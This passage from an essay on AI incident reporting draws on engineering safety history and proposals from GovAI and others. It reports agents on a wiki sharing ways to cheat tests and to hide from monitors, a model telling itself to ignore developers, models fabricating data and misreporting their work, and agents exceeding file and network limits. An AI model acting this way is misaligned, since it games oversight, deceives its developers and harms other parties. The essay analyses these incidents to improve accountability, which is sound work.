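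Aircraft engineers use the limit of validity to handle a milder version of this problem. An AI developer could attach a similar limit to each safety assumption, so that the assumption expires with each new model until someone retests it. This would require a lot of repeated testing, but it could reveal that a monitor had stopped working.

The fast pace also helps AI developers by giving them more experience to draw on. SpaceX had 18 launches to learn from before CRS-7, whereas Anthropic could search 481 million records of what its models had done. AI developers can therefore learn about common, mild failures from many examples, almost as a factory does, but they have much less experience of severe ones.

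AI development teams also lack a settled theory of failure. The Paris law lets engineers estimate how long a crack will take to become dangerous, but no comparable formula predicts how long a model's habit of cheating in training will take to turn into a break-in. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that an engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning.

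Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people exaggerate how much machine learning differs from ordinary software, which has also always surprised the people who wrote it. They blame the belief that machine learning is unique for developers' neglect of established methods such as writing down requirements. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents.

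Their argument works less well for a system that may behave differently when tested. The Comet's cabin split in a water tank much as it had in the air, because metal responds to the same stresses whether or not it is being tested. An AI model may recognise a test, and some of OpenAI's agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an aircraft. This makes the lesson of Davis-Besse, where auditors read the paperwork without looking at the reactor lid, more important for AI, and it applies equally to reading a model's account of its own work.

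Competition probably does the most to weaken the older lessons. Most of INPO's founders had regional monopolies, whereas Barkett and colleagues think the pressure on AI developers has few precedents outside wartime. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for keeping up the pace, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A common rule, like the one for aircraft fatigue, is also more valuable when competition is strong, because no company loses ground by following a rule that also binds its rivals.

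Finally, AI developers share few standards. NASA had a written requirement that the shuttle's tank shed no dangerous debris, so the Columbia investigators could trace how people stopped enforcing it. When an industry has no such requirement, whatever its companies do becomes the standard, and nobody can easily show that one of them has departed from it.

### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, although other outlets give figures from 15,000 to 18,000.

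For about two months, agents had used the wiki to share ways to cheat on the tests OpenAI was giving them. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down.

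Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks, and unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

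This distinction has some merit, because anyone could edit the wiki without breaking in, whereas at Hugging Face the agents attacked another company's systems. But both groups of agents found somewhere to write and exchanged ways around their restrictions. An early account of the wiki would have given other developers a reason to search their own records for message boards. It would also have helped Congress. After the Hugging Face breach, two congressmen asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

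### Six disclosures, with deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a procedure for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company published six cases with it. The earliest was from October 2025, so the public learned of that case about eleven months later.

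An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Another model, asked for earnings figures, searched public code for leaked access keys, failed to get the figures and made them up.

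The other three cases involved files and messages. One model worked out an answer itself, then uploaded it to a public website so that it could cite a source. Models in supposedly separate training tasks left each other requests and answers in one of OpenAI's software stores. Agents told to use only local files put a shared workbook on the internet.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that the company set no timetable for complex cases, which will usually involve other organisations.

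That is a large exception. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track without a deadline. The wiki incident might have too, since the site belonged to someone else. OpenAI may publish a short notice before it finishes a complex investigation, but it hasn't promised to.

The procedure is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to report similar cases.

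If OpenAI now publishes more cases than its competitors, it may look like the most dangerous developer simply because it is the most open. Edmondson's hospital units had the same problem. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and anyone comparing companies would need to know how hard each one had looked for it.

### Why the law did not require disclosure

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since followed with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is aimed at catastrophes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or a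 billion dollars of damage in one incident.

State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold for compulsory reporting, and a wiki full of unwanted posts falls much further below it. OpenAI's compliance framework also deals mainly with released models and covers internal ones only in some cases, although agents in training and testing caused most of the trouble in 2026. Post-incident reviews are optional under the framework, since the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed".

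The European rules come closer. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. (Nolan reports a limit of two days for the most severe incidents.) The wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, because the agents did not break in and did no obvious serious harm.

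OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. Such reports go to the authorities, not the public, so a European regulator could know about a failure while every other developer remained exposed to it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, proposed changes two days after OpenAI published its procedure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

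1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it.
5. Specify which records developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

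The first two would probably have covered the wiki. The fourth deals with a practical difficulty, since the Nightingale researchers had to rely on account names and visitors' addresses to link the agents to OpenAI.

The near-miss rule could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Anthropic had to use Claude to go through 9.2 million suspicious records, which would be too many for any agency to read if the law treated each one as a near miss. A narrower rule might cover cases where an agent gets past a restriction and reaches a system outside its task. That would cover the wiki but not a model that merely fudged an answer.

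Legal protection can also make it harder to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim point out that systems for learning and systems for accountability usually need opposite designs, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer a report. They suggest running the two separately, as aviation does. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, puts more weight on compulsion. He wants lawmakers to expand existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it.

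### What incident databases can teach

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with public databases. The AI Incident Database is one of the largest. Its founders took aviation as their model, but its editors rely mostly on press reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents the database held in March 2025, with 4,743 related reports.

Companies often explain what went wrong after a cybersecurity failure, and the editors had asked developers to do the same. They had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none of the five detailed what the company had learned or would do differently. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians, or quotations that journalists had obtained.

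The collection is also a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. Surprising stories and stories in English are overrepresented, and a few contributors submitted many of the reports. A rise in reports of one type of incident may mean only that a contributor became interested in it.

Collecting incident reports automatically doesn't ensure that they contain the detail engineers need. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), includes an AI-written explanation that attributes the loss to "malfunction and misalignment" in how the model interpreted instructions and permissions. To prevent a similar loss, an engineer would need to know which instructions and permissions the model misinterpreted, and why.

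In the database, large technology companies were often easy to identify as responsible for incidents, yet many of those incidents drew little or no formal response. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, the company published a blog post, but when Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because so few incidents had any response.

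After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the car's design and management. He could do so because public investigators had examined the crash as a transport accident and published their findings. This is some of the best evidence for investigating AI incidents the same way, though it is a single case.

### Five proposed mechanisms

Reporting channels for staff would cost less than the other proposals. OpenAI has one, and employees can appeal to senior leadership if their request for disclosure is refused. Barkett and colleagues would go further, requiring managers to record every safety objection and answer it in writing, and letting objections bypass managers who are under pressure to release a product. They also recommend an anonymous reporting system outside the company, like the one NASA runs for pilots.

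Reuters' account of the wiki incident suggests why a reporting system outside the company matters. Staff apparently knew about the wiki, but an appeal to senior leaders would have gone to the people who had reportedly decided to say nothing. Anonymity may be harder to protect than in aviation, though, because removing the names from a report won't hide who sent it if only a small team works on the training run.

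The second mechanism is to decide in advance which anomalies stop work automatically. Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive. Barkett and colleagues would allow wider use of a model only with positive evidence that it is safe, and would give the power to halt it to people who don't decide on its release. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step towards this, but in September a run that should have shut down automatically kept going.

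The usual objection to pausing a job at every alarm is that many alarms are false. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Only nine of its roughly 209 alarms are real, so staff will soon expect the next one to be false. But AI developers can often pause a job and restart it from a saved copy, which NASA could not do with a shuttle in flight. If each pause wastes an hour of computing time, 200 false alarms may be acceptable, provided that nobody has to argue for each pause.

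GovAI also wants independent investigation, as do Barkett and colleagues, who cite the NTSB as a model. The review of the Hugging Face breach shows that this independence is missing now. OpenAI set the terms for the reviewers, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had a few days at its offices and covered roughly the week of the breach, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal thinks groups like METR must also weigh how hard they can press a company that could end their access.

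A public body would have the power to insist on access, but it would need people who understand the systems, and Barkett and colleagues accept that most of this expertise develops inside the companies. The NTSB handles a similar problem by borrowing experts from manufacturers while keeping control of the investigation. Finishing investigations quickly enough is harder. If an investigation takes a year, the company will have replaced the model before the report appears, and only the findings about training, monitoring and management will probably still be useful.

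The fourth proposal is sharing between companies. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Wei and Heim favour collecting reports from many kinds of people, and note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They stress that a shared database needs support from industry and government, which the existing AI databases lack.

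Developers have reasons to limit what they publish about failures. A useful report may reveal how a company trains its models, and a detailed account of an escape could help an attacker. OpenAI says security and legal duties can delay its reports. A small confidential group of engineers could exchange technical details sooner than companies could publish them. But the exchange would help only the group's members, and the public couldn't check whether members acted on what they heard.

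The last proposal would require a developer to complete a safety case, also called an *assurance case*, before training continues. The developer makes a limited claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training", lists the evidence for it, and names the people who must defend, challenge and judge the claim. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

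In OpenAI's September incident, one assumption in the safety case was false, but staff could see exactly which belief to revise because somebody had written it down.

A safety case also needs a critic with some power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or others saw it as a formality. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. An employee whose bonus depends on a successful launch would lack independence.

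### Are AI developers normalising deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift towards disaster that preceded the loss of Challenger, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Three Mile Island accident. They describe four causes. Competition makes safety work seem like an obstacle. Each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer. Teams fail to share information. The companies also largely define and conduct their own safety checks, much as Boeing did. A company can therefore complete every required check and still be drifting towards disaster.

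OpenAI's explanation for its silence about the wiki fits this account. It said it had treated the episode as similar to behaviour it had already reported. NASA's managers likewise closed cases of falling foam as "in-family" because foam had fallen before. Both organisations considered a warning less worth discussing because it was familiar. The comparison has limits, because OpenAI was deciding what to publish, and it apparently stopped the agents when it found them.

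Some former employees support the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders all left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its approach to safety. Barkett and colleagues say that several accounts from people who left describe standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible trouble. These accounts come from people who know the company well, but they can't show how common the concern is, because employees who leave contented rarely publish their reasons.

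Barkett and colleagues acknowledge how little this proves. They picked their three cases because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The evidence from AI companies is also consistent with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although they doubt that awareness alone is enough.

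Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Fried and Sabin for the company, attributing the incidents to models that had improved faster than expected and internal practices that the company could change. He also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". His statement shows far less confidence than NASA had in 1985. The pauses in August and September also count against the claim that OpenAI had come to accept such behaviour as normal, though they came only after the company had harmed others.

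Kroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a longer list of disasters. They describe organisations that underestimate risk, reward speed, are always in a rush, assume a system is safe if its parts are, let operators take the blame, and discourage bad news. Meta's chief operating officer, for example, once named her conference room "Only Good News".

Kroll and colleagues warn managers against responding by ordering a better safety culture, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision stands only if the organisation has already agreed to bear a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. An AI developer that wants engineers to stop suspicious training runs would probably achieve more by leaving the release date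 out of their performance reviews, and by backing the first engineer who stops a run that turns out to be fine, than by giving a speech about openness.

The paper draws on cases and sets aside questions about hypothetical future AI, so it does not estimate how much each measure, such as an independent critic or a slower schedule, reduces the risk. Its warning about culture also applies to the five mechanisms, because a company could formally adopt all of them and still base its decisions on the release date.

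### Learning or erosion?

Developers often rewrite their safety policies, and a weaker rule may reflect either better knowledge or lower standards. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing many revisions with the events that came before them. If a company were learning, its revisions would follow new information about safety and would qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If its standards were eroding, its revisions would follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and turn exceptions for competition into permanent rules.

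In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing development, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is that a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead.

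The obvious objection is that the new condition removes the pledge to stop when it matters most, in a close race, where a company is most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same condition, only one that was well ahead of the others would have to pause, so the pledge would bind at most one developer at a time.

The condition looks like erosion by Barkett and colleagues' test, because it depends on competitors and not on how dangerous the model is. But Anthropic also built the new policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could give outsiders more information. It then stopped changing its training environments for about a month that spring, though no pledge required it to. The pause shows some willingness to lose time, although rechecking training tasks is a smaller sacrifice than halting a more capable model while a competitor catches up.

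The test is ambiguous when a competitor releases a stronger model, because the release is both a competitive event and new information about what such models can do. A revision soon afterwards could be a response to either. The direction of the change does not resolve the ambiguity, because relaxing a limit is sometimes right, as it was when the team at the invented power station relaxed its 10-second limit.

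Silicon Valley Bank made a change that looked similar but went badly. Kroll and colleagues describe how its risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the resulting run destroyed it. The change had the form of double-loop learning, since the bank revised assumptions after an unwelcome result.

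The power station's revision rested on new evidence about the hazard, but Anthropic's condition does not, since a competitor having a similar model does not make a model without adequate safeguards any safer. The company may instead have learned that a pause by one developer would not slow the others, which could justify the change if the evidence is good. Outsiders could judge this more easily if developers published, with every revision, the evidence that prompted it and any current or planned work that the old rule would have stopped.
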